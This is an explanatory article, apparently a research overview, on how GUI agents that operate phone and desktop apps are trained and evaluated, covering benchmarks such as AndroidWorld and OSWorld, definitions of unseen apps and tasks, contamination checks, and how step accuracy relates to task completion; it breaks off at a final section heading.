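# How GUI agents perform on apps and task instructions absent from their training

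## How agents that operate apps are trained and tested

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating a graphical user interface, meaning the windows, buttons and menus of a phone, computer or website. It reads the screen, then taps, types and scrolls as a person would. Older automation scripts relied on fixed screen positions or the internal names of page elements, and they broke when a developer moved a button. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GUI agents can in principle work in any program that a person can operate, including old or closed software that other programs can't connect to.

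*ANDROIDWORLD* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of Android apps at over two million. AndroidControl, the most varied collection of recorded phone tasks when it appeared in 2024, covers 833 apps. An agent in ordinary use will keep running into apps, tasks and wordings that were absent from its training, and researchers want to know how much accuracy it loses when it does.

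### One task, screen by screen

"Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am" is one of the requests that Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, quote from AndroidControl. One attempt at such a task is an episode. An episode consists of steps, and a step is one screen together with the single action that the agent or person takes on it. In a typical clock app the episode might run like this:

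| Screen | Instruction for this step | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Home screen | open the clock app | open app: Clock |
| List of alarms | add a new alarm | click: "Add alarm" |
| Clock face with the hours | set the hours to 6 | click: 6 |
| Clock face with the minutes | choose the morning | click: AM |
| Same clock face | confirm the time | click: OK |
| New alarm with a row of weekdays | repeat it on Saturdays | click: Saturday |
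| List of alarms, the new one switched on | (none) | stop |

The request as a whole is a high-level instruction, which states the goal but not the steps. The middle column holds low-level instructions, each of which describes one step. AndroidControl contains both kinds because its annotators typed a short description of each action before taking it, as if instructing someone else.

Having both high-level and low-level instructions lets researchers separate two abilities. An agent that gets only the high-level instruction must work out the order of the steps and find each control. An agent that gets a low-level instruction mostly just has to find the control. The field calls this grounding, which means locating the place on the screen that an intended action refers to. Some systems use one model to plan and another to turn an instruction like "click the add button" into a position.

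At every step the agent receives the instruction, the current screen and usually some record of what it has already done. The screen comes as a screenshot, a list of interface elements, or both. Android supplies the list through its accessibility tree, a description of the screen meant for aids such as screen readers. Li and colleagues built an agent that works from the list alone. Each entry gives an element's type, text, position and state, such as whether a switch is on. Screens in AndroidControl have about 200 elements on average, so the researchers kept only those with a text description, plus switches and text fields. This shortens the input but leaves out, for example, a plus-shaped button that the app's developer never labelled. Li and colleagues point out that popular apps tend to have better labels. An agent that depends on such lists may therefore do worse in an obscure app for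 a reason unrelated to its training.

The same agent receives a text description of its earlier actions, but not the earlier screens. At the third row of the table, its history would be "opened Clock, clicked Add alarm".

The agent returns one action from a fixed set, called its action space. AndroidControl's action space has eight actions: click, long press, type text, scroll, go to the home screen, go back, open an app, and wait. Li and colleagues added a ninth, "terminate", which the agent uses to declare the task complete or impossible. The recordings contained no such action, so they inserted one at the end of every episode for the agent to learn from.

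Other projects give the agent a different set of actions. In the live phone tests in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026), the agent taps at a pair of screen coordinates and has no command for opening an app by name, so it has to find the icon. Picking an element from a list and locating a point on an image are different grounding problems, so the scores are hard to compare even when the apps are the same.

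### Prompting and fine-tuning

The quickest way to build an agent is to prompt a general model. The developer gives it the instruction, the screen and the menu of actions, and asks for the next action. Prompting without worked examples is called zero-shot, and prompting with a few is called few-shot. Neither changes the model. In a 2024 survey by Li and colleagues, prompted agents completed from 12% of tasks on desktop computers to 46% on phones. Agents with task-specific training had reached up to 80%, though on websites and tasks similar to those in their training. General models have improved a lot since then.

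Fine-tuning means training a general model further on the target task, here usually with human demonstrations. Each recorded step becomes one training example. The model receives the instruction, the screen and the history, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the action the person took more likely. A demonstration of the alarm task yields seven training examples, including the stop. Because the model learns by imitation, this method is limited by what people happened to record. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead tries tasks itself, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely.

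Adjusting all the numbers in a large model takes a great deal of memory, and many researchers use a cheaper method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, its weight matrices. LoRA freezes these and trains a small add-on beside them. Where the original model uses a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted one uses

*W* + *BA*,

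in which *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. Training changes only *B* and *A*. The number *r* is the rank, and it sets the size of the add-on. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. Its add-on holds 32,768 at rank 4 and 524,288 at rank 64, which is still only about 3% of the original. A higher rank leaves room for a more complicated change in the model's behaviour. A very low one might be enough to teach a model the format of its answers and too little to teach it how hundreds of apps work, so the rank matters when researchers ask what fine-tuning can achieve.

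### Two ways of testing

In offline evaluation, the tester shows the agent a stored screen from a human demonstration instead of a running app, asks for the next action and compares the answer with what the person did. The tester then shows the next stored screen, whatever the agent answered. The share of matching steps is the step accuracy. This method needs few resources, is repeatable, and works for apps that need a login or cost money, because nobody has to open them again. But many tasks can be done well in more than one way. When setting an alarm for Saturday, for example, an agent could type the time where the demonstrator used the clock face, or choose the day before the hour, and a comparison with one recording may count either as an error. The agent also can't notice a wrong tap and go back. Rawles and colleagues call the method potentially misleading for these reasons.

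In live evaluation, the agent acts in a running app and is scored on the outcome. The standard test for phones is AndroidWorld, which Rawles and colleagues built from 116 task templates in 20 apps. A template is an instruction with blanks, such as a calendar entry with an open date and title, and the software fills the blanks at random for each run. Before each run, it also sets up the phone, an emulated Pixel 6 running Android 13. The app versions are fixed, and the clock always starts at the same minute of 15 October 2023. When the agent stops, a program inspects the device, for example to see whether the right message is in the message database. The score is the task success rate, the share of tasks completed, regardless of the steps the agent took. This control limits the choice of apps. All of them are open-source programs or parts of Android, and none requires an account, which excludes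 most of the apps people have on their phones.

### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

Testers have to decide how closely the test should resemble the training. An in-domain split consists of episodes drawn at random from the same pool as the training episodes. The agent has not trained on these episodes, but it has probably trained on others from the same apps. An unseen split consists of episodes whose app, task or app category the researchers kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the accuracy on the in-domain split minus the accuracy on the unseen split, in percentage points.

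The cause of the gap is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Suppose every clock app in the training data had a round plus button at the bottom of the screen and a clock face for choosing the hour. Another app may put "New alarm" in a menu at the top and require the user to type the time. The goal is still to set an alarm, but the agent has learned to tap in places that are wrong for this app.

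An agent can also cause a distribution shift itself, even in an app it knows well. People who record demonstrations seldom make mistakes, so the recordings contain few screens that follow a mistake. One wrong tap may take the agent to a screen unlike any in its training, where another error is more likely. Hu and colleagues restate a known mathematical result about this problem. If ε is the chance of an error at each step and *H* is the number of steps, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to *Hε* without distribution shift. With distribution shift, the total error can grow in proportion to *H*²*ε* in the worst case, so doubling the length of a task would quadruple it. An agent that recognises its errors can recover and do better than this, but the result explains why testers treat long tasks as a separate difficulty.

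### Scores in late 2026

When Rawles and colleagues introduced AndroidWorld, the best agent they tested completed 30.6% of the tasks, while people completed 80%. Developers have since reported scores above 90%, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark as saturated for specialised agents on simpler tasks within one app.

Other researchers do not always get the same top scores when they re-run an agent. *AndroidFlux* (2026) lists a published score of 97.4% for an agent called FinalRun, but a score of 71.55% in its own re-run. In *Coati* (2026), the same agent solved 59.9% of tasks in a single trial. The underlying models and the software around them may have differed, so none of the three scores can be treated as the correct one. Re-runs can also produce higher scores. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model with a published score of 69.4%, reached 75.86% in one *AndroidFlux*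 re-run and 66.38% in another. The agent that *Coati* introduces averaged 86.5% over three trials, which ranged from 82.8% to 89.7%. A difference of a few points between two agents on this benchmark means little unless both ran several times under the same conditions.

OSWorld is the desktop counterpart of AndroidWorld, with 369 tasks that take a person about two minutes each. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results for the revised test, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%. Research models with fewer resources score lower. The best one in *PACT* (2026), a study of training methods, completed 44.17% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, and its phone version completed 68.97% of those in AndroidWorld.

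Agents do worse on longer tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) consists of 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from a pile of receipts and emails, that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, fully completed 20.6% of them. Newer models do better. The highest full-completion rate on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* is 44.33%, for Claude Opus 5, but the leaderboard also lists that model at the same effort setting with 31.43%, without explaining the difference.

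Most of the much higher scores published for these long tasks measure partial completion. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. According to the research group Epoch AI, an agent must satisfy all of them to complete the task, while the partial score is the average share it satisfies, so an agent with a partial score near 90% may still leave many tasks unfinished. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives partial scores on a subset of the later version 2.1: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra on version 2.0. Steel, which tracks published results, warns that releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading. It also notes that OpenAI's figure for Astra covers only a subset of the tasks, and that Anthropic modified both tasks and grading for its run of an earlier model, Fable 5.1.

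The drop from 90% on short tasks to 44% on long ones should be attributed to task length rather than unfamiliar software. XLANG Lab's analysis of the failures found that agents handled individual controls well but lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived halfway through, and skipped the final check. These problems could occur even in an app that the agent knows thoroughly.

A high score on short tasks also doesn't show how well an agent will do elsewhere. AndroidWorld's 20 apps have been public since 2024, so developers can prepare for them. *AndroidFlux* describes FinalRun as the original AndroidWorld agent plus "app knowledge". OSWorld runs on Ubuntu with programs such as LibreOffice, but far more people use Windows and Microsoft Office, where the exact steps differ. Epoch AI suspects the difference matters little, because there is some evidence that skill carries over and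 large developers probably train on every common system.

Tran and colleagues tested phone agents directly by giving them the same goals in different apps. They argue that a benchmark that ties each task to one app cannot distinguish an agent that understands the task from one that knows the app. In their test, "set an alarm for 6:00 PM" counts as done in any clock app once an active alarm exists for that time. Eleven agents completed 38.7% of tasks in the apps that AndroidWorld uses and 27.3% in other apps of the same kind. Part of that drop could be because the new apps are harder for any user, although the researchers kept only tasks that a person could finish in each app with the same basic actions.

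## What makes an app, a task or a wording unseen

Researchers use "unseen" to describe different kinds of test material. Tran and colleagues changed the app and kept the goal, while others keep the app and change the goal, or change both. The term means little unless the tester specifies whether the app, the task or the wording was absent from training. An agent's training may have included the app but not the task, or the task but not the way a user phrases it.

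### Degrees of novelty

Suppose an agent's training included one contacts app with one task template, "create a contact for {name} with the number {number}". The table lists the changes a tester could then make, from smallest to largest.

| What is new | Test task | What the agent already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Values in a known template | "Create a contact for Bob Clark with the number 555 0137" | The same sentence with other names, and the same screens |
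| Wording of a known task | "Put Bob Clark in my phone book, he's on 555 0137" | The goal and the screens |
| Template in a known app | "Delete Bob Clark from my contacts" | The app, but not this task |
| App in a known category | "Create a contact for Bob Clark...", in a different contacts app | The goal, and one app of the same kind |
| Category | The same request, for an agent with no contacts app in its training | Other kinds of app, such as calendars and maps |

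The easiest way to make an instruction new is to change the values in it. Testing the effect of new wording separately is harder. AndroidControl's annotators wrote their own instructions, and its 15,283 demonstrations cover 14,548 different ones, so a test episode from the same pool will usually have both new values and new wording.

The last two rows depend on who draws up the categories. Tran and colleagues separate contacts apps from text-messaging apps. *TransBench* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a single communication category, which could hold both. If an agent was trained on messaging apps, a contacts app would fall in a new category under the first scheme but perhaps in a known one under the second.

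The rows are ordered by how much of the training should carry over, but a lower row is not always harder. Lu and colleagues tested only grounding, which means finding a control on a single screenshot. They fine-tuned the model Aria-UI on 18 apps from seven categories, then tested it on 35 other apps from those categories and 28 apps from different ones. Accuracy rose in both groups, but only slightly more in the familiar categories. For grounding, an app from a new category may therefore be hardly more difficult than a new app from a familiar one. A new category could make more difference on whole tasks, since the agent must also work out the order of the steps.

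Task and app can also change independently, which a single ordering doesn't show. Tran and colleagues keep the goal, the values and the starting state the same across apps. They write a separate checking program for each app because each stores its data differently. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, instead hold out apps together with all their templates, so the agent meets new software and new tasks at once. A low score on their test therefore can't be attributed to the new apps alone. Li and colleagues point out a related overlap in AndroidControl, where episodes from unseen categories also count towards the unseen-app and unseen-task splits.

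The table omits one kind of novelty, in which the app and task are the same but the screen shows another person's records. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) describes this case as underexplored. For example, deleting Bob Clark from a list of three contacts would fall in the same row as deleting him from a list of 900 that includes two Bob Clarks.

### The formal version

Researchers usually describe step-by-step decisions with a Markov decision process. It consists of the states an environment can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward. For a phone task, the state is the screen and what has happened so far, an action is a tap or typed text, and the reward is 1 if the task is complete at the end and 0 otherwise.

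A Markov decision process describes one fixed environment. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) extended the idea to a family of environments. Each context *c* has its own Markov decision process, and all share the same states and actions. Their example was a website that learns how to serve its visitors. The context included details such as the visitor's age, location and device, which the website could not observe and which did not change during a visit. With GUI agents, the software is the environment instead of the learner. The context is also easier to observe, since the agent has the instruction and can usually tell which app is open.

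Gu and colleagues apply this model to phones. Their context is a task instance, a template or an app, depending on the test, and stays fixed for the whole episode.

The rules of the test come from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who call it zero-shot policy transfer. A policy, written *π*, is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The researcher picks a set of training contexts *T* and a set of test contexts *U*. The agent learns only in *T*, and its score is its expected reward in *U* with no further training. When the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure, the score is

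*J*(*π*) = Σ *p*(*c*) · *s*(*π*, *c*), summed over every *c* in *U*,

where *s*(*π*, *c*) is the probability that the agent completes the task in context *c*, and *p*(*c*) is the weight of that context. The weights add up to 1.

Kirk and colleagues allow *T* and *U* to overlap. In one of their examples, a set of video games called Procgen, the agent trains on 200 levels and the test draws on all levels, including those 200. Gu and colleagues add the condition that the two sets share no members. What counts as unseen under this condition depends on whether a context is an instance, a template or an app. Creating a contact for Bob Clark and creating one for Ivan Adams are separate instances, but they share a template and an app. If each instance is a context, an in-domain split is also an unseen split.

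Weighting every app equally can give a very different score from weighting every template equally. In the unseen-app test of Gu and colleagues, 8 of the 16 templates belong to one recipe app. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks in that app and 20% in each of the other four. Its score is 40% if every template counts equally and 28% if every app does. Tran and colleagues weight apps equally.

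The definition allows learning within an episode. An agent that opens the wrong menu, keeps this in its history and tries another menu still counts as zero-shot. If it saves a note about the menu for its next task, that is test-time adaptation, and the score no longer measures zero-shot performance.

Kirk and colleagues measure the generalisation gap by comparing an agent's test score with its score on the training contexts *T*, rather than with its score on an in-domain split. They warn that an agent acting at random will have a gap of about zero, and that an easier test set can hide a drop in performance. They recommend reporting the gap only alongside the test score.

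Two further distinctions from the survey apply to GUI agents. One is whether the training and test contexts come from the same distribution. Ten apps held out at random from a hundred are unseen but come from the same distribution as the rest, whereas holding out every contacts app makes the two distributions differ. The other is whether a test combines familiar parts in a new way. For example, an agent might have learned to add and delete contacts in one app, but only to add them in another. Deleting a contact in the second app would then be a new combination of a known app and a known task.

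### Cases near the boundary

An update can make a known app partly new. Lu and colleagues compared old and new Android versions of the same apps and found significant differences on 74.6% of the screens. In the 20 pairs of screens they examined element by element, 29.6% of the elements were unchanged, 30.8% were new, 14.0% had disappeared, and the rest had a different position, text or icon.

*MAGNET* (2026) distinguishes appearance drift, in which a control looks different but does the same thing, from workflow drift, in which the steps change. *SKILL.nb* (2026) documents similar changes in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. In version 15.7, users opened a project's history by clicking its number of commits (saved changes). Version 16.11 had a History button for this, and in version 18.9 the button was in a different place.

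Grounding accuracy seems to hold up fairly well under such changes. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from old versions, Aria-UI found the right element on new versions 88.4% of the time, up from 81.4%. Even on elements that the old versions lacked, its accuracy rose from 80.2% to 87.5%. Results for whole tasks are less encouraging. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) collected 176 tasks in paired old and new versions of 20 apps, and three fine-tuned models did noticeably worse on the newer versions even when they received the correct steps for the older ones. *REBASE* (2026) found that agents did worse on new versions of nine apps when they reused paths recorded before the update. In both cases, the outdated guidance may explain part of the loss, rather than the new screens. Still, treating each version as a separate context is safer, and Tran and colleagues publish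 the version of every app they use.

Two apps with different names can be almost identical to use. Many developers build their screens from the same library of ready-made controls, so two contacts apps may share a round plus button, a form and a Save button in the same corner. A train-test split by app name counts one of them as unseen even if the agent has trained on the other. Tran and colleagues recorded six properties of each candidate app's interface, such as the depth of its menus and how standard its controls were, and removed near-duplicates. This makes their benchmark a better test of unfamiliar interfaces, but it may overstate how much performance would drop on a randomly chosen contacts app, which could well resemble one from training.

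A new app may also require a routine that the agent already knows. Adding a client in a sales app means filling in a name and a number and pressing Save, much as in a contacts app, although the two apps belong to different categories. Gu and colleagues report a similar transfer between task templates. Their agent learned to delete a particular recipe from a list without training on that template, and they attribute this to another template, which involved searching for food by name. Success on this unseen task is weak evidence that the agent can work out an unfamiliar procedure.

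Conversely, a familiar control can behave in a new way, which counting unfamiliar elements would not reveal. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents that call software tools by name instead of operating screens. They distinguish tools that are only renamed from tools that keep their name but work differently. In one of their tests, a tool that multiplied by 0.5 during training multiplies by 0.1 instead. The equivalent on a phone would be a contacts app whose plus button creates a group instead of a contact.

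The web version of a known phone app keeps the user's data and many of the labels but changes the layout. Lu and colleagues treat the platform as a separate dimension from version and app. Training on old Android versions raised Aria-UI's accuracy on websites from 66.9% to 73.6%, while an equally large mix of Android, iOS and web examples raised it to 76.5%. Training on 4,000 web examples alone left it at 66.5%, so a lack of web data can't fully explain the model's errors on websites. Phones and browsers also allow different actions, such as swipes and long presses on phones and right clicks and hovering in browsers. A contextual Markov decision process has one set of actions for all contexts, so the comparison fits that definition only if the agent uses the same basic actions on both, such as clicking at a pair of coordinates.

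Some researchers use a whole second dataset in place of a held-out split. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls AndroidControl and a similar dataset, AITZ, in-distribution and uses GUI-Odyssey, which has longer tasks that move between apps, as the out-of-distribution test. The apps, the task length and the need to switch apps all change at once, and the habits of the people who recorded the tasks may change too.

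The measured generalisation gap can depend on which dataset is treated as familiar. Without the method under test, Qwen3-VL-8B gets 55.56% of steps right on AndroidControl, 44.52% on AITZ and 52.07% on GUI-Odyssey. If GUI-Odyssey is the unfamiliar dataset, the gap would be 3.49 points measured from AndroidControl but −7.55 points measured from AITZ, as if unfamiliar data were easier. A second dataset also doesn't guarantee new apps. AndroidControl includes Gmail, Amazon and Spotify, which another large collection may well contain.

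A cross-dataset test is more useful for comparing two methods on the same material. Yu and colleagues' method improved Qwen3-VL-8B by 1.53 points on AndroidControl and 1.10 on AITZ, but by only 0.06 on GUI-Odyssey. Little of the benefit carried over to GUI-Odyssey, though the test can't show which difference between the datasets was responsible.

### Unknown training data

All these definitions assume that the tester knows which contexts were in the training data. Tran and colleagues note that outsiders generally don't know this for commercial models or models with special GUI training, so they do not present their benchmark as a strict test of unseen apps. A model may have learned about a supposedly new app from demonstrations, screenshots or a written manual. If so, the measured drop in performance is probably smaller than it would be in a truly unfamiliar app.

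Most GUI agents are trained in several stages, and a split between training and test data can be strict for one stage but not for another. Pretraining on a vast range of text and often images comes first, sometimes followed by training on GUI demonstrations, and then by any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the testers add. Gu and colleagues used separate apps for reinforcement learning and testing, and checked by hand that no task instance appeared in both sets. But they started from UI-TARS, which had already been fine-tuned on a large collection of GUI demonstrations. If those included clock apps, the clock app in their test was unseen only during reinforcement learning. Their experiment can still measure what reinforcement learning adds, because the models before and after it share the same earlier exposure, but it can't establish how the agent would do in an app absent from every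 stage.

Results from tests for memorised data are hard to interpret. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) looked for signs that models had trained on medical test questions. One of its methods checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to a shuffled one, as it should if it has memorised the test file. Two of 12 combinations of model and benchmark gave a significant result. The study attributes one signal to the way the benchmark groups its images, and no longer treats another as proof that a model had trained on both images and text.

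Testers can instead choose material newer than the model's training data. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that check software for security flaws, included five projects with flaws dated 10 to 12 months after the model's known training cutoff. The GUI equivalent is an app released after the cutoff. If the cutoff date is right, the model can't have seen that app in training, but a new contacts app may still closely resemble older ones.

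Simulated apps give researchers more control over what an agent has seen in training. Lv and colleagues invented their own tools, kept every type of variation in the 880 test examples out of the 6,050 training examples, and in one test replaced the tools' names with random strings. However, their tasks are simple calculations and map queries, which makes them less realistic. Once a simulated app is published, other developers can also train on it, so it is no longer certain to be unseen.

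Researchers can search open training sets for images that also appear in benchmarks. *FineVision* (2025), which describes an open collection of images and text that includes GUI data, reports that 1.02% of the collection's images also appear in common benchmarks, against 2.15% to 3.05% for similar collections. Removing the shared images lowered the scores of models trained on FineVision by 1.6 points and those of models trained on the other collections by roughly 2.7 to 3.7 points, so even a small overlap can inflate a result.

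*Tmax* (2026), which trains agents to use a command line, checks for overlap in text by flagging any training task that shares a run of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) with a test task. It found no overlap in its own data. The same check would work poorly for phone tasks. Some AndroidControl instructions are only about eight words long and may not contain 13 tokens, and the check would also miss a paraphrase of a longer instruction. A better way to find out whether an app is unseen would be to search the training data for the app's name and screens. This is possible with an open dataset, but the search covers only the stage of training that used that dataset.

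## Scoring single steps, and how the score relates to finishing a task

Much of the evidence on unseen apps is step accuracy, because recorded demonstrations cover far more apps than live tests do. Users care about finished tasks, but the same step accuracy can correspond to very different completion rates.

### From one prediction to a score

In the alarm example, the person clicked 6 on the clock face with the hours. To score an agent's prediction for that screen, a program compares the type of the action, here a click, and then its argument, here the position. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, a study of how to train agents on recorded tasks, count a step as correct only if the type, any typed text and any coordinates all match. Over *N* steps, the score is

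step accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *tᵢ* · *aᵢ*,

where *tᵢ* is 1 if the type matches on step *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *aᵢ* is the same for the argument. An action without an argument, such as going back, needs only the right type.

An agent that clicks 7 scores zero for this step, but its next screen and history still come from the recording, as if it had clicked 6. Every step has the same weight, so a 20-step episode affects the result four times as much as a five-step one.

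Yang and colleagues also report a looser score, Pass@4, which counts a step as correct if any of four attempts matches. With high-level instructions, the model UI-TARS-1.5-7B gets 45.2% on a single attempt and 63.1% on Pass@4. An agent on a real phone acts on its first answer, so the single-attempt score is more relevant.

### How close is close enough

Two people who press the same button rarely touch the same pixel, so testers need a rule for deciding whether an agent's click matches the recorded one. The strictest rule requires the predicted point to lie within a small distance, sometimes zero, of the recorded point. Another rule accepts any point inside the target element's bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses the element.

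*Learning with Challenges* (2026), a study of training data for phone agents, describes a more lenient rule. A click counts as correct if its distance from the recorded point is at most 14% of the screen, or if it lands inside the region that an image-segmentation model marks as the target. On a screen 2,400 pixels high, 14% of the height is 336 pixels. That is enough to reach neighbouring rows of a settings list, so an agent that taps Bluetooth instead of Wi-Fi might still get credit.

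Typed text raises the same problem. During training, Yang and colleagues accept text whose word-level F1 score is above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the agent's words that appear in the recorded text with the share of the recorded words that the agent produced. "Call Bob at 6 PM" and "Call Bob at 7 PM" have four of their five words in common, so their F1 is 0.8 and the rule would accept the wrong time.

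Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, measured the effect of the click rule by scoring five models on AndroidControl's high-level instructions, first by distance to the recorded point and then by bounding box. The scores rose by 6.9 to 11.5 points. The click rule can't explain all of this increase, because accuracy on action types alone also changed, and a rule about positions should leave it unchanged. For Qwen3-VL-235B, that accuracy went from 67.3% to 82.9%. For the other four models it changed by only 0.7 to 2.1 points, so most of their gain probably comes from the rule.

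The change also reversed a ranking. InfiGUI-R1 beat the team's own model, Magma-R1, by 59.0% to 57.6% when scored by distance, but Magma-R1 led by 69.1% to 67.6% when scored by bounding box.

A generalisation gap is therefore meaningful only if both test sets use the same scoring rule. Even then, a fixed distance threshold is lenient in an app with small, crowded buttons and strict in an app with large ones, so the rule can make the measured gap larger or smaller.

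### From steps to tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* steps of a task right with probability *pⁿ*. Suppose its step accuracy is 71% in familiar apps and 59% in unfamiliar ones. It would then complete 18% of five-step tasks in familiar apps and 7% in unfamiliar ones. The gap would barely change, from 12 points to 11, but the agent would now be about two and a half times as likely to succeed in a familiar app as in an unfamiliar one.

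| Step accuracy | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 7% | 0.5% | below 0.01% |
| 71% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To complete 95% of five-step tasks, the agent needs about 99% per step. For ten-step tasks it needs about 99.5%.

Real steps may not be independent. Some papers report both step accuracy and the share of tasks in which every step matched the recording, so independence can be checked. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) tested several models on 545 steps from 109 tasks in popular Chinese apps, averaging five steps per task. *BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao et al., 2025) used a much larger dataset, Auto-UI, with about 8.1 steps per task. The fourth column below gives *pⁿ*, with *n* set to these averages.

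| Test data | Model | Step accuracy | All steps right, if independent | All steps right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese apps | UI-TARS-7B | 75.1% | 23.9% | 22.4% |
| Chinese apps | UI-TARS-72B | 80.5% | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| Chinese apps | UItron-72B | 84.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| Auto-UI | GPT-4o | 55.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Auto-UI | Qwen-VL | 68.8% | 4.8% | 17.0% |
| Auto-UI | BacktrackAgent | 78.0% | 13.5% | 29.7% |

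In the Chinese apps, the calculated figures are close to the measured percentages. The measured percentages fit whole numbers of tasks out of 116 rather than 109, but a total of 116 would raise the calculated figures by only about two points, leaving them still close. On Auto-UI, the calculated figures are too low, by a factor of two for the best model and almost 20 for GPT-4o.

Differences between tasks can explain this. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right in half of its five-step tasks and 47% in the other half. Its overall step accuracy is 71%, and it completes about 40% of the tasks, nearly all of them in the easy half. If it had a 71% chance of getting each step right in every task, it would complete only 18%. Mixing short and long tasks has a similar effect, because an agent can often finish a short task without an error.

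Differences in difficulty between the steps of one task have the opposite effect, making completion less likely than the formula predicts. If every five-step task contained one control that the agent always missed, its step accuracy could be 80% while it completed nothing. An unfamiliar app might well have ordinary menus and forms but one unusual date picker that causes this problem. The figures of 18% and 7% are therefore rough estimates for short tasks of similar difficulty, and the formula shouldn't be used to predict success on long or mixed ones.

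### Mistakes that the recording hides

Even the measured figures in the table describe an agent that always continues from the correct screen. They leave out the distribution shift caused by an agent's own mistakes, which on a live device adds to the shift caused by a new app.

The recorded screens also give the agent hints. If the person searched for a recipe instead of browsing, the next stored screen is the search page, so the agent no longer has to choose between the two.

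*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents the *H*²*ε* bound that Hu and colleagues apply to GUI agents. Here *ε* is the error rate on the screens that a demonstrator visits, and a failed step adds at most one unit of loss.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The agent makes its first error at step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t* − 1). If it is lost from then on, it fails at that step and every later one, which makes *H* − *t* + 1 failed steps. The expected number of failed steps is

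Σ *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t* − 1) · (*H* − *t* + 1), summed over *t* from 1 to *H*,

and this is never more than *H*²*ε*. With an error rate of 1%, it comes to 0.53 failed steps in a ten-step task and 1.97 in a 20-step task, nearly four times as many. An agent that recovered at once would average 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and colleagues also give a condition for slower growth. Let *ε* now be the error rate on the screens the agent itself reaches, and let *u* be the most that one mistake can add to the cost if an expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *uHε*. On a phone, *u* is small for a mistake like opening the wrong tab, which pressing Back fixes, and large for one like sending a message to the wrong person.

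Offline evaluation measures the error rate only on the screens the demonstrator visited. An agent in an unfamiliar app may not notice a mistake or know how to recover from it, and its error rate would then be higher on the screens its own actions lead to. The drop in performance on unfamiliar apps could therefore be larger on a live device than in offline evaluation.

### Correct actions that count as errors

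Offline scoring can also make an agent look worse than it is, because it counts only the recorded route as correct, even if other routes would also work. Yang and colleagues call this partial verifiability, meaning that matching the recorded action is good evidence that the agent was right, but departing from it is weak evidence of a mistake.

In one AndroidControl task, the user wants a recipe for venison goulash, and the recorded action is to type the dish's name. An agent that first clicks the search bar gets no credit, although this is sensible. Leung and colleagues accept both actions in their corrected version of the dataset.

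A low-level instruction such as "click the search bar" removes most of this ambiguity because it specifies the route the person took. GUI-Libra-8B, one of the models that Yang and colleagues trained, gets 64.3% of steps right with high-level instructions and 88.9% with low-level ones. The low-level instructions also remove the need to plan, so alternative routes can account for only part of the difference.

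Wu and colleagues measured this more directly on Mobile3M, a dataset that stores apps as networks of connected screens. Their agent matched the whole recorded sequence in 33.5% of tasks but reached the recorded final page in 54.1%. The six other fine-tuned models in their comparison scored 15 to 18 points higher on reaching the final page than on matching the whole sequence. Some of these extra successes may be false, since an agent can reach the right page after entering the wrong details.

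*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists ColorBench, MobiFlow and DAC-Bench as offline benchmarks that accept more than one route. ColorBench and MobiFlow represent an app as a graph, in which each node is a screen and each link is an action that leads from one screen to another. The agent can leave the demonstrator's route as long as the graph contains the links it takes. Zhang and colleagues object that these graphs still don't capture how content and controls change in a live app.

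The GraceBench benchmark uses graphs to analyse live runs on physical phones. Eleven models attempted 169 tasks in ten apps, each with a short and a detailed instruction. Of the successful runs, 51.24% contained a departure from the valid routes or a loop. AI models labelled the individual steps, and people checked a 10% sample. Evidently, these agents often succeed by recovering from such detours, and comparing their steps with a single recording gives no credit for the recovery.

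### Offline and live scores compared

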